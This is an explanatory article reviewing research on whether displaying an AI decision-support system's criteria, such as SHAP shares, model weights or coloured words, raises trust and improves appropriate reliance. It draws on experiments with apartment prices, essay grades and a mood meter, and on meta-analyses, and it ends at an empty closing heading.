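# Showing an AI system's decision criteria: when it builds trust and when it undermines it

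## What is shown, and how trust in it is measured

A decision support system recommends or predicts something, and a person makes the final decision. Lenders use such systems to assess applicants, and doctors use them to help with diagnoses. The system works from factors, also called features, which are pieces of information such as a person's income or age, or a word in a text. Its decision criteria are the factors it uses and the weight it gives each one. Many systems can display these criteria next to their advice, and much research on these displays starts from the assumption that they increase trust. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, describe the evidence for that assumption as mixed and inconclusive.

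*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates the idea with a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has the flu. The screen lists the symptoms behind the prediction. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor already knows a good deal about flu and can use the list to check the software. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite a medical data set in which patient ID numbers correlated heavily with the outcome, so a model trained on it could look accurate for no medical reason. A doctor who saw the ID number at the top of the list would rightly trust the prediction less, so a good display sometimes lowers trust.

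### Ways of showing the criteria

A model that adds up a few weighted factors hardly needs a separate explanation, because its designers can show the weights. Lundberg and Lee (2017) call a simple model its own best explanation in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Complex models have no such short list, so designers use feature attribution, which assigns each factor a share of a single prediction.

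When the input is text, the shares usually appear as highlighted words. Ribeiro and colleagues applied this to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, but the highlighting revealed a problem that was not visible from the accuracy figure. The highlighted words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

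SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee, is one of the best-known ways to compute the shares. A starting value plus all the shares equals the prediction. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) compared six chart types and used a toy model to teach participants SHAP. The model predicts whether someone should wear a coat. For a day with hail, a temperature of 23 and a wind of 10 mph, it gives a probability of 0.861. The chart starts at a base value of 0.638, the average prediction before the model has any information about the day. The three weather factors then change this value, one by +0.26, another by −0.12 and the third by +0.08. The total is 0.858, which differs slightly from 0.861 because of rounding.

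To see where the contributions come from, imagine revealing the factors one at a time and noting how far the average prediction moves at each step. The order can matter. Hail might raise the prediction a lot while the temperature is still unknown, and hardly at all once the model has registered that it is freezing. SHAP therefore averages each factor's step over every possible order, of which there are six for three factors. Lundberg and Lee proved that only this rule meets three conditions together:

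- The shares add up exactly to the prediction.
- A missing factor gets no share.
- If the model changes so that a factor contributes more, or as much as before, its share does not shrink.

The number of combinations doubles with every added factor and passes a million at twenty factors, so software generally estimates the shares instead of computing them exactly. For a plain weighted sum of independent factors, no averaging over combinations is needed, and a factor's share is its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

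LIME, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered versions of the case and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a weighted sum to those predictions, giving the most influence to the versions closest to the original, and displays the sum's weights.

A share such as the +0.26 on the coat chart compares the day in question with an average. Readers can easily mistake it for a forecast that the prediction would drop by 0.26 if that factor were different. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the outcome to change, which for a refused loan applicant might be a somewhat higher income. It leaves out how much every other factor counted.

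Designers can also have the system give written reasons. Often a separate component writes these, after training on explanations that people wrote. The text may read very well, but nothing in that training ties it to the computation that produced the prediction.

### Faithful or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use written reasons of this sort to distinguish faithful explanations, which reflect what the system actually used, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. An explanation can have either quality without the other. They suggest that plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination for someone like a judge, who takes an explanation of a reoffending prediction as a true account of how the model reached it.

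People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model just by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers instead test faithfulness on the model, for instance by erasing the words ranked highest in the explanation and checking whether the prediction changes.

A display can improve users' decisions without faithfully showing how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. Users would soon find the highlighted words more convincing, accept more of the right answers and perform better, even though the highlighting would have no connection with how the system reached those answers. The example is contrived, but it shows that better decisions in an experiment do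 not establish that the display was faithful.

Attribution methods can disagree about the same prediction, even though software computes the shares from the model itself. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both methods put the factors in the same order. They trace much of this disagreement to choices that users rarely see. To calculate the share of hail, for example, the software has to replace the real precipitation with a value from other days. It can draw from all days, which produces odd combinations such as hail in summer heat, or only from days that match this one on the factors it has not replaced. Both procedures are defensible, but in general they agree only when the factors are independent,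 and weather factors are not. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which attribution is correct usually makes no sense until someone has stated the assumptions behind it. Users who see a bar chart of factors are unlikely to be told these assumptions.

Explanations of complex models probably can't be perfectly faithful, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model and task.

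### Attitudes and actions

Trust is a person's attitude towards the system, roughly the expectation that it will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Visser and colleagues distinguish it from trustworthiness, a property of the system that would justify that attitude. People often trust systems that do not deserve it, and they also fail to trust some that do.

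Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. Kaufman and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 6, how much they trusted a model to approve or deny a loan for them and for others. They also asked whether the model was accurate and whether computer models in general "can be trusted to make human decisions". People's answers to that last question may have little to do with the model they were shown, so it helps to check which questions went into a trust score before comparing it with another.

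Reliance is whether a person follows the advice or overrides it. A doctor short of time may follow advice they distrust, and a confident doctor may ignore a system they think well of. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

Experiments often also measure perceived fairness and comprehension. Perceived fairness is how fair people judge the system to be. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, measured it by asking how much people agreed with statements such as "The AI's procedures are free of bias." It can differ from the fairness of the outcomes, which depends on facts such as whether errors fall equally on women and men. Comprehension is how well people understand what the model did. Unlike the other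 measures, it is tested with questions that have right answers. Kaufman and colleagues asked people what the model would decide, which factor had the most predictive power and which factors pushed towards yes or no.

None of these measures records whether people follow the right advice. For that, researchers have to sort each decision by whether the advice was correct:

| | The person follows the advice | The person overrides the advice |
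|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct decision | Under-reliance: a wrong decision |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: a wrong decision | Correct decision |

Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Studies need to measure both over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). If they measured only over-reliance, a display that scared people into rejecting all advice would look successful. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found that 13 reported over-reliance separately, but only 8 did so for under-reliance.

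People may also follow advice simply because they had already reached the same answer. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants therefore decided alone first, then saw the advice and could revise their decision. The scheme in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) covers only cases where the person and the system initially disagree and one of them is right, because the final decision then shows whether the person chose the better answer. This gives clearer evidence, but Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues point out that many real decisions have no separate first step, and that people may cling to an answer once they have given it.

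### Following more advice and judging it better

Take a system whose advice is right in 80 of 100 yes/no cases. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding wrong advice always produces the correct one. Three ways of treating the advice give these scores:

| How people treat the advice | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice overridden (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
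| Follow 90% of all advice, right or wrong | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Follow everything | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Follow 90% of right and 50% of wrong advice | 72 | 10 | 82 |

Suppose that displaying the criteria moves people from following 90% of the advice to following all of it. They make six more correct decisions, so experimenters can truthfully report that the display improved accuracy. But these people have not become better at judging advice. They used to override two of the system's errors, if only by luck, and now they override none. The people who score 82 follow less advice than those who score 74 (82 pieces against 90), but they make more correct decisions because they are better at choosing which pieces to follow.

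Schoeffer and colleagues give the general rule for people who cannot tell right advice from wrong. With this system, their expected score is 20 plus 0.6 times the percentage of advice they follow, so it cannot exceed the system's own 80. They can expect six more correct decisions per 100 for every ten-point rise in that percentage, and six fewer for every ten-point drop if a display makes them warier of all advice.

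The size of the effect depends on how good the advice is. If the system were right in half the cases, following more of its advice would change nothing, and below half it would do harm. Researchers often choose the mix of right and wrong advice in an experiment, so they partly decide whether a general rise in trust will look like a success.

Someone with good judgement can still get a low score. A person who follows 60% of the right advice and only 10% of the wrong advice makes 66 correct decisions out of 100, 48 by accepting right advice and 18 by rejecting wrong advice. That person distinguishes good advice from bad better than anyone in the table, but distrusts the system so much that they reject 40% of the right advice. A display that raised trust in general might help them.

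Showing an AI system's decision criteria may change how much people trust the system or how well they tell its good advice from bad. Questionnaires can measure only the first effect. Measuring the second requires recording what people did when the advice was right and, separately, what they did when it was wrong.

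## Apartment prices: a model with its weights on the screen

When a model only adds up a few weighted factors, displaying the weights shows exactly how it reaches its answer. If showing decision criteria helps people judge advice, it should help here. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments, in which a total of 3,800 people estimated what apartments had sold for. The model was far simpler than most current systems, but the experiments are still a good base case because little differed between the groups apart from how the model was presented.

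### The same prices on different screens

The apartments came from sales on the Upper West Side of New York between 2013 and 2015. The researchers recruited members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, its maintenance fee and its distance from the subway. Some people had a model that used two of these facts, and others had one that used all eight. Within each group, about half saw the model's weights and half saw only its predicted price. The first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, also included a fifth group with no model.

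The two-factor model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, it therefore predicts $1,015,000; the apartment sold for $925,000. The researchers rounded predictions to the nearest $100,000 and chose ordinary apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions were the same, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the display.

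Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, rated their confidence in it and estimated the sale price themselves. The gap between their guess and the prediction measured how well they could anticipate the model, and the gap between their own estimate and the prediction measured how closely they followed it.

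The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The two-factor model priced it at $1,190,000, but it had sold for $649,000. The other was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the model priced it at $1,516,000. Both prices were too high because the model adds the full $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so moving away from the model was the right thing to do.

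### Predicting the model, following it and correcting it

People who saw the two weights were much better than anyone else at guessing the model's predictions. Those who saw eight did worst, behind even those who saw no weights.

Better understanding did not lead people to follow the model more closely. On the ten ordinary apartments, people who saw a model with two visible weights strayed as far from its predictions as people whose model had eight hidden weights. People with a model were more accurate than people without one, but less accurate than the model itself, so on average their adjustments made the estimates worse. The two groups' models differed in both the number of factors and their visibility, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. In an unplanned analysis of all the groups, people who saw eight weights strayed furthest from the model and made the largest errors.

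The group that saw the model's two weights rated their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than the other group did, but they didn't follow the predictions more closely. The difference in confidence was no longer significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not. On the two-bathroom apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in their distance from the model's price, but those who saw the weights were further from the real price. People with no model did better on that apartment than people who had one. Participants under-relied on the model for ordinary apartments and over-relied on it for strange ones. Showing the weights made the over-reliance worse without correcting the under-reliance.

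This last effect did not appear in every version of the experiment:

| Version | People | What the researchers changed | Did visible weights make people correct the three-bathroom price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York prices | 1,250 | Original design | Yes |
| Typical US prices | 750 | Divided prices by ten | Yes |
| Own estimate first | 1,000 | Asked for estimates of all twelve apartments before introducing the model | No difference |
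| Warning | 800 | Used only the two-factor model, and warned half the participants about odd layouts | Yes without the warning, no with it |

### Why visible weights could hide an error

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is overload, where someone busy with the model's numbers has less attention left to notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms. The other is anchoring, where people's estimates shift toward a number they have already seen.

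In the first two versions, people gave their final estimate of the price with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who could see the weights had guessed the prediction well, so for the strange apartments the guess on their screen was too high a price. Those who could not see the weights assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout and guessed too low, which happened to pull their final estimates towards a more sensible price. When people had priced every apartment before seeing the model, the number on the screen was their own first estimate, and the difference between the groups disappeared.

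The version with the warning separates the two causes. The researchers removed the anchor by leaving out the guessing step, but people who saw the weights still corrected the model less than people who didn't. This held for both the 726-square-foot apartment and an even more unusual one, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet and a model estimate of $1,140,000. A red message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual then removed the difference for the larger apartment. For the smaller one, the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant.

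The effect can therefore occur without the anchor, and attention looks like the better explanation. "Overload" may be too strong a word, because this display contained only two weights and a fixed deduction. Nobody recorded where participants looked. The simple, sensible-looking arithmetic may also have made the price seem justified, and the warning may have given people a reason to doubt it.

The display may also shape people's own estimates. In a pilot for the third version, people who had seen the two weights gave first estimates close to the model's before they saw its prediction for that apartment. The researchers suspect that they had learned the price per bathroom and per square foot and were using these to make their estimates. This is useful for ordinary apartments, but people who have learned the model's rule will tend to repeat its mistake when an apartment has too many bathrooms.

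The weights did expose the flaw to the researchers, who saw that the model overvalued extra bathrooms and designed apartments that it would misprice. But a display that helps people find faults in a model may not help people who are pricing twelve apartments for a flat payment of $2.50. For people doing the pricing, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend flagging unusual cases, asking for an independent estimate first and perhaps hiding the weights until someone asks for them, though they did not test the last idea. Their evidence of harm comes from a few strange apartments, most of them invented, and from laypeople who lost nothing by being wrong.

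### Learning how the advice turned out

People can also judge a system by its results. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) directly compared the effects of explanations and feedback on results in two experiments with 1,511 people. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw the estimate of a model that was right about 79% of the time, and could revise their own. Some also saw a bar chart of the factors that mattered to the model, either in general or for that particular couple, while others saw no chart. In half the conditions, participants also received outcome feedback, learning after each couple whether the second date had happened.

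Ahn and colleagues measured reliance by weight of advice, the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person moves. Someone who starts at 40%, sees a prediction of 80% and settles on 60% has moved half the way, for a weight of 0.5. A weight above 1 means the person went past the advice, and a negative weight means they moved away from it.

Outcome feedback raised the weight of advice by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts' effects were about half that size or less. Only one of the four comparisons between a chart and no chart was statistically significant, and the effect depended on how the researchers handled cases where people already nearly agreed with the model. Neither kind of chart made people's predictions detectably more accurate.

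Feedback did not improve accuracy much either. It reduced errors in one experiment, but in the other the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. This was partly because feedback pushed people to extremes. They went past the advice in 21% of cases, up from 8%, and moved away from it in 7%, up from 3%. People who had followed the model and then found that their own first estimate was better relied on it less for the next couple. That reaction is understandable but not very sensible, because a model that is right 79% of the time will regularly be wrong, and one miss is weak evidence about the next case.

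People can learn from feedback how good a system is overall, which they cannot learn from seeing its weights on a screen. They still have to work out which predictions are wrong. In many real decisions, feedback also arrives late or never. A lender who turns down an applicant, for example, does not find out whether that person would have repaid.

### Explanations that pull in two directions

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of a less reliable system than the apartment and dating models, which were mostly worth following. Its 200 participants judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. 102 of them also saw SHAP shares for a few factors, while the other 98 saw the answer alone. The underlying model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its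 input data until it was right only half the time. Participants could therefore gain only by choosing better which advice to follow.

Participants were not good at choosing when to follow the advice. Over the twelve cars, each switched from a correct answer to wrong advice about once on average, and from a wrong answer to correct advice only 0.6 times.

After the task, participants filled in a questionnaire about how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent it seemed and how far it was responsible for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues used the answers to trace two opposing effects. People who found the reasoning clear also tended to think the AI competent and hold it responsible, and both attitudes were associated with following more wrong advice (+0.43). With those attitudes held constant, clarity was associated with following less wrong advice (−0.26). The net association was +0.17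 for both wrong and correct advice, so people who found the system clear followed more of its advice whether it was right or wrong.

The account is plausible, but the evidence that the display caused any of this is thin. Although the researchers assigned the display at random, they could not assign how clear people found it. The display's correlations with trust in the AI's competence (0.10) and with following wrong advice (0.11) were both below the roughly 0.14 needed for statistical significance with 200 people. People also answered the questionnaire after making their decisions, so some may have rated the AI as competent because they had just followed it.

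### Whether these results are typical

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), the largest meta-analysis on trust considered here, combined the results of 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. The link is real but weak. Squaring the correlation shows that about 4% of the differences in trust go along with explainability.

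The correlations behind this average also vary widely. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78%, meaning that sampling error does not explain 78% of the variation between results. They estimate that the true correlation has a variance of 0.009 across studies (a standard deviation of a little under 0.1), which implies that it lies between almost zero and about 0.4 in most settings. The near-absence of an effect in the car experiment is within the expected range, though at its low end.

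*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled studies of classification tasks from 27 articles. People who got AI advice with an explanation did better than people with no support. The most relevant comparison for performance is with people who got the same kind of advice without an explanation, and there the additional gain was small across 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, which suggests that even this small average may be too high. The type of explanation (feature attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples) made no significant difference.

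Other meta-analyses test whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone. They report differences as Hedges' g, which uses standard deviations so that researchers can combine studies with different scales. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, drew on more than 100 experiments and found that the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than the stronger partner alone when that partner was the human, but worse when it was the AI.

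The same researchers have since built a version that updates itself, in which AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers. It covers only generative AI, which excludes price models like the one for apartments. In its October 2026 release, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61). In the 171 comparisons that allowed the test, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). I² was about 93% for both figures, so neither predicts well how any single application will perform.

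Participants in the apartment experiments fit this typical pattern, as they were more accurate than people without a model but less accurate than the model itself. It is much less certain that visible criteria usually make errors harder to spot, because a pooled accuracy score combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong.

*AutoAnalysis* has one finding in favour of explanations. The gain over people working alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations. But that gain includes the benefit of the advice itself, and Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Experiments with explanations may also differ from the others in many ways, such as the task or the quality of the AI. Haag's comparison with unexplained advice is the better guide to what the explanation adds.

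### What a pooled trust score leaves out

Of the 90 studies that Atf and Lewis combined, 60 measured trust by questionnaire. Questionnaire scores can rise without any change in behaviour, as the confidence ratings did in the first apartment experiment. They can also rise along with mistakes. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), which tested explanations including a conversational assistant, higher trust partly accounted for an increase in over-reliance and was not reliably associated with appropriate reliance.

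A good display should raise trust in a sound system and lower it in a faulty one. If researchers tested such a display on equal numbers of sound and faulty systems and pooled the results, the rises and falls could cancel out, leaving an average correlation between explanation and trust close to zero. A display that raised trust equally in every system would produce a much higher correlation. The correlation of 0.2 therefore doesn't show whether explanations have helped people place their trust well.

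### A few seconds per explanation

All of this assumes that people read what is on the screen. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) started with the same assumption in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, but dropped it after looking at their data. Their 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. One group saw no explanation. The others saw how much each factor mattered, shown as highlighting in the student's data, a bar chart or text.

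In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The researchers had also hidden an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the explanations, and 87% of those who saw that explanation missed it. The researchers later decided that they had hidden the instruction too well. It was also in the easiest case of the set, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so people had little reason to read on.

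Skimming did not seem to reduce accuracy. Final answers were correct 75% of the time when people took under two seconds and 67% when they took more than twenty, probably because hard cases take longer. Overall accuracy rose from 65.5% before the advice to 72.3% after it, almost exactly the AI's accuracy.

The form of the explanation made a large difference even though the information was the same. When the AI disagreed with someone's first answer, the odds that they would switch were about five times as high with a bar chart as with no explanation, and six and a half times as high with text. Both estimates are very imprecise. Text was especially persuasive for people with no previous experience of AI, who switched in 77% of the cases where the AI was right and 73% of those where it was wrong. The text persuaded them to switch without helping them tell whether the AI was right. People with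 experience of AI switched less after reading the text and were somewhat more selective, switching in 51% of cases when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong.

Spillner and colleagues looked for these patterns after their original plan had failed, so other researchers need to confirm them. The clearest pattern is that people paid less attention when the AI agreed with their first answer, taking only about half as long over their final decision as when it contradicted them.

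## Essay grades and a mood meter: explaining a result that surprises

If people pay more attention when an AI contradicts them, the same explanation may affect them differently when the result surprises them. Researchers use the term "expectation violation" for a gap between the result a person expected and the result the system gave. Two well-known studies measured this gap, one with essay grades and the other with a meter that rated the mood of a text. In both, people received an assessment of their own writing but no advice, so the results concern trust, not reliance.

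### Three messages about a grade

René Kizilcec got the idea from a university class in which each teaching assistant had graded a different group of students. Students with harsh graders complained, then calmed down when the instructor promised to correct the grades statistically. But when the instructor published the original grades next to the adjusted ones, the students were upset again.

In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) looked for the same pattern among 103 people on an online course. They graded their own and one another's essays, and their certificates depended on the peer grades. An algorithm combined these grades and corrected for peers who marked harshly, leniently or unreliably. The algorithm set everyone's grade, but Kizilcec randomly varied what the accompanying message disclosed.

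In the low-transparency group, 39 learners read a single sentence: "Your computed grade is X, which is the grade you received from your peers." The 34 in the medium group read that the grade was based on their peers' grades "and adjusted for their bias and accuracy in grading". They also read that bias and accuracy were estimated with "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades". Such an algorithm repeatedly uses its current estimate of the grades to work out how harsh each grader is, then uses that to improve the grades. The 30 learners in the high group got the same explanation and also saw each peer's raw grade and how the algorithm had adjusted it.

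On the same page, learners rated how well they understood the grading, how fair it was, how accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted learners as disappointed if they had scored their own essay more than two points above the grade they received.

| Message | Trust, disappointed learners | Trust, other learners | Gap |
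|---|---|---|---|
| Low: one sentence | 3.02 | 4.18 | 1.16 |
| Medium: how the adjustment works | 3.72 | 3.70 | −0.02 |
| High: the same, plus the raw grades | 2.77 | 3.89 | 1.12 |

Among learners who got the one-sentence message (the low group), those who were disappointed trusted the grading much less than the others did. The gap also appeared in the high group, which saw the raw grades as well as an explanation of how the adjustment worked, but not in the medium group, which read only the explanation. Greater disappointment went with lower trust in the low group (a correlation of −0.59) and the high group (−0.55), but there was no detectable correlation in the medium group.

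### Whether medium transparency is best

Kizilcec described the relation between transparency and trust as bell-shaped and recommended "not too little and not too much". The advice spread through an article in the *Harvard Business Review*. WARC, a marketing research service, summarised the article, and the Living Library, an online digest, reported the conclusion that users "don't need – or even want – extremely high levels of transparency".

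The experiment supports a narrower claim, that trust peaked after the message with the middle amount of information only among disappointed learners. Learners who got roughly the grade they expected gave their highest trust score, 4.18, after the message with the least information. Across all learners, trust did not differ significantly between the three messages, so there was no main effect of transparency (p = 0.42).

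Even the disappearance of the gap is partly bad news, because some of it came from lower trust among learners who had no complaint about their grade. Trust was 0.70 higher with the medium message than with the low one among disappointed learners, but 0.48 lower among the others, which accounts for about 40% of the narrowing.

The groups were also small, because splitting 103 people by message and by disappointment leaves about 17 in each. If the groups were roughly equal in size, the standard errors are about 0.4 for the rise of 0.70 and about 0.3 for the fall of 0.48, so chance could have produced either. The drop of 0.95 among disappointed learners between the medium and high messages is more than twice its standard error, so it is less likely to be due to chance. Kizilcec's overall test of whether the effect of disappointment depended on the message was significant, but not by much (p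 = 0.035).

If trust did fall among the satisfied learners, the low-transparency sentence may be the reason. It described their grade as the one their peers had given and did not mention the algorithm. Most learners on such courses believed that peer grades were simple averages. Some of them may have trusted the grade more because they did not know that software had changed it.

The three messages differ in content as well as length. The medium message explains a procedure and presents it as a remedy for biased grading, while the high message adds figures about the learner's own result. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether more detail about the procedure would have reduced trust. Learners also rated their understanding lower after the high message than after the medium one. Understanding is part of the trust score, so some of the drop in that score may reflect confusion rather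 than lost trust.

We also can't tell from the experiment whether the disappointed learners deserved better grades. The medium message would reassure learners who overrated a weak essay and got an accurate grade, but it would also reassure learners whose peers misjudged a good essay and who have good reason to distrust the grade.

### A meter that reads one word at a time

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, used a system whose criteria were much easier to display. Their "E-meter" rated how positive or negative a text was while the user typed. It calculated a weighted sum over 600 words, using weights learned from 6,249 short entries whose writers had rated their own moods. Its ratings differed from the writers' own by about 16 points out of 100 on average.

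One version showed only a gauge, which filled and turned green for positive writing and emptied and turned red for negative writing. The other also coloured each word the model knew, using the same scale from green to red. Because the model only added up word scores, the colours showed almost everything it did.

Springer and Whittaker began with twelve students, who thought aloud as they wrote about a recent emotional experience. Half saw the colours as they typed, and the rest could call them up after finishing. One student with only the gauge suspected that it was responding to tone of voice, or moving at random. Another called the meter inaccurate, then worked out from the colours that it had scored a passage about a best friend's arrest word by word and counted "best friend" as positive. This explained the bad rating, and the student thought better of the system.

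A third student had assumed that the meter compared the numbers of positive and negative words. The colours didn't fit that assumption, because one strongly negative word can outweigh several mildly positive ones. "I had a solid theory before, but it's falling apart," the student said.

The main experiment had 41 participants from Mechanical Turk, of whom 23 saw only the gauge and 18 also saw the colours. Each wrote at least 100 words about an emotional experience, then rated how positive the writing was, how positive the meter's assessment was and how accurate the meter was. The difference between the first two ratings measured expectation violation.

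With the gauge alone, this difference correlated with perceived accuracy at −0.898. That is hardly surprising, since these people had almost nothing to judge the meter by except whether its reading matched their own. With the colours, the correlation was −0.175, which is indistinguishable from zero. A sample of eighteen people gives only an imprecise estimate (the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.3), but the difference between the two groups' correlations is too large to attribute to chance.

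People who saw the colours rated the meter as more accurate than people who didn't when their result was far from what they expected, but as less accurate when it was close. Springer and Whittaker support this with a regression in which the interaction between the colours and the gap from expectation is significant (p = 0.022). Some standard errors in their table do not fit the p-values beside them, so the correlations are safer evidence.

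### Why the colours helped some people and hurt others

Someone who writes about an awful week and gets a positive reading has no idea what the meter is doing. One participant guessed that it measured typing speed. The colours give users a workable explanation, which is that the meter scores words and scored a few of them badly. The result is still wrong, but the mistake now looks limited and understandable. One user wrote that the meter had rated the words "almost correctly".

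Users whose gauge moves as expected already have a theory of how the meter works, often that it processes the passage much as a human reader would. The colours mostly show them its mistakes. One participant had written "I was not thrilled" and saw that the meter rated "thrilled" as very positive. Others objected that it ignored context. The overall rating might still be right, but Springer and Whittaker suggest that users gave these specific errors too much weight.

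This explanation comes largely from interviews and written comments. The main experiment measured whether the result matched people's expectations, but not whether they had a theory of the system. The two probably go together, though someone with a clear theory can still be surprised by a rating.

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, found more signs that the plain gauge made the system seem better than it was. After watching animations of both versions, their 74 participants expected the coloured one to be slightly more accurate. After using both, 37 preferred each version, and participants' trust in the two did not differ. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the plain version said that it took the context of their writing into account, but both versions ran on the same model, which did not.

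### Three explanations, none of which fits everything

Kizilcec draws on the theory of procedural justice, which holds that people can accept a bad outcome, such as an unfavourable court ruling, if they think the procedure behind it was fair. This would explain why disappointed learners trusted the grading more after reading how the algorithm corrected for harsh graders. But the high message contained the same account of the procedure, so the theory alone doesn't explain why trust was lower there. Kizilcec suggests that the raw grades either confused people or drew their attention back to the result. Fairness is less relevant to the mood meter, where a wrong rating had no consequences for anyone.

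Kizilcec's other explanation is that surprise makes people scrutinize a result and look for reasons, while people who get what they expected rely on a general impression. If so, only surprised people should respond to an explanation. Other research supports the idea that surprise makes people look for reasons. In Riveiro and Thill (2022), participants considered scenarios with an automated text classifier, and most wanted no explanation when its output matched their expectations. When it did not, they preferred an explanation of how the classifier worked. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to ordinary users, one person said they might "not even waste my time" checking the reasons behind a prediction they expected.

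But the mood meter's satisfied users did respond to the colours, which lowered their opinion of the system. One likely reason is that the colours were hard to ignore. A learner who is happy with a grade can skip a paragraph about an algorithm, but the colours appeared in users' own sentences as they typed. Thirteen of the 74 people who tried both versions said the colouring was distracting, although a workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions.

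Fixation on visible flaws explains this loss of confidence better than scrutiny does. Springer and Whittaker also point out that in conversation, people normally explain themselves only when something needs explaining. An unrequested explanation of a result that looked fine may suggest that something is wrong.

Both studies found that some explanation can reassure people whose result surprised them, but the effect of detail differed. Learners who saw individual grades lost the benefit of the explanation, while meter users who saw individual words gained confidence. A raw grade may give a disappointed learner new grounds for complaint, whereas a coloured word can show a puzzled user where the rating came from. The tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast is another reason to doubt that there is one best amount of transparency.

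### Reassurance about bad results

Much of the satisfied users' loss of confidence may have been deserved, though Springer and Whittaker treat it mainly as a problem for designers. The meter's typical error was large, and it ignored context, so a user who stops believing that it understands whole passages is right. Not every objection was sound, though. Several people took the slightly negative colour of "I" for a mistake, although research has linked frequent use of the word to low mood.

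The reassurance is more worrying. People whose result looked badly wrong thought better of the meter because they could see how it worked, even though the colours didn't correct the rating. Springer and Whittaker infer that transparency could lower people's confidence in a system that is usually right, because they notice its few errors, and improve their opinion of an inaccurate one. If they are right, this kind of display moves trust the wrong way in both cases. But they say designers must draw attention to errors when the stakes are high, and that doctors, for example, should question a system's predictions rather than simply defer to them.

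### What later studies found

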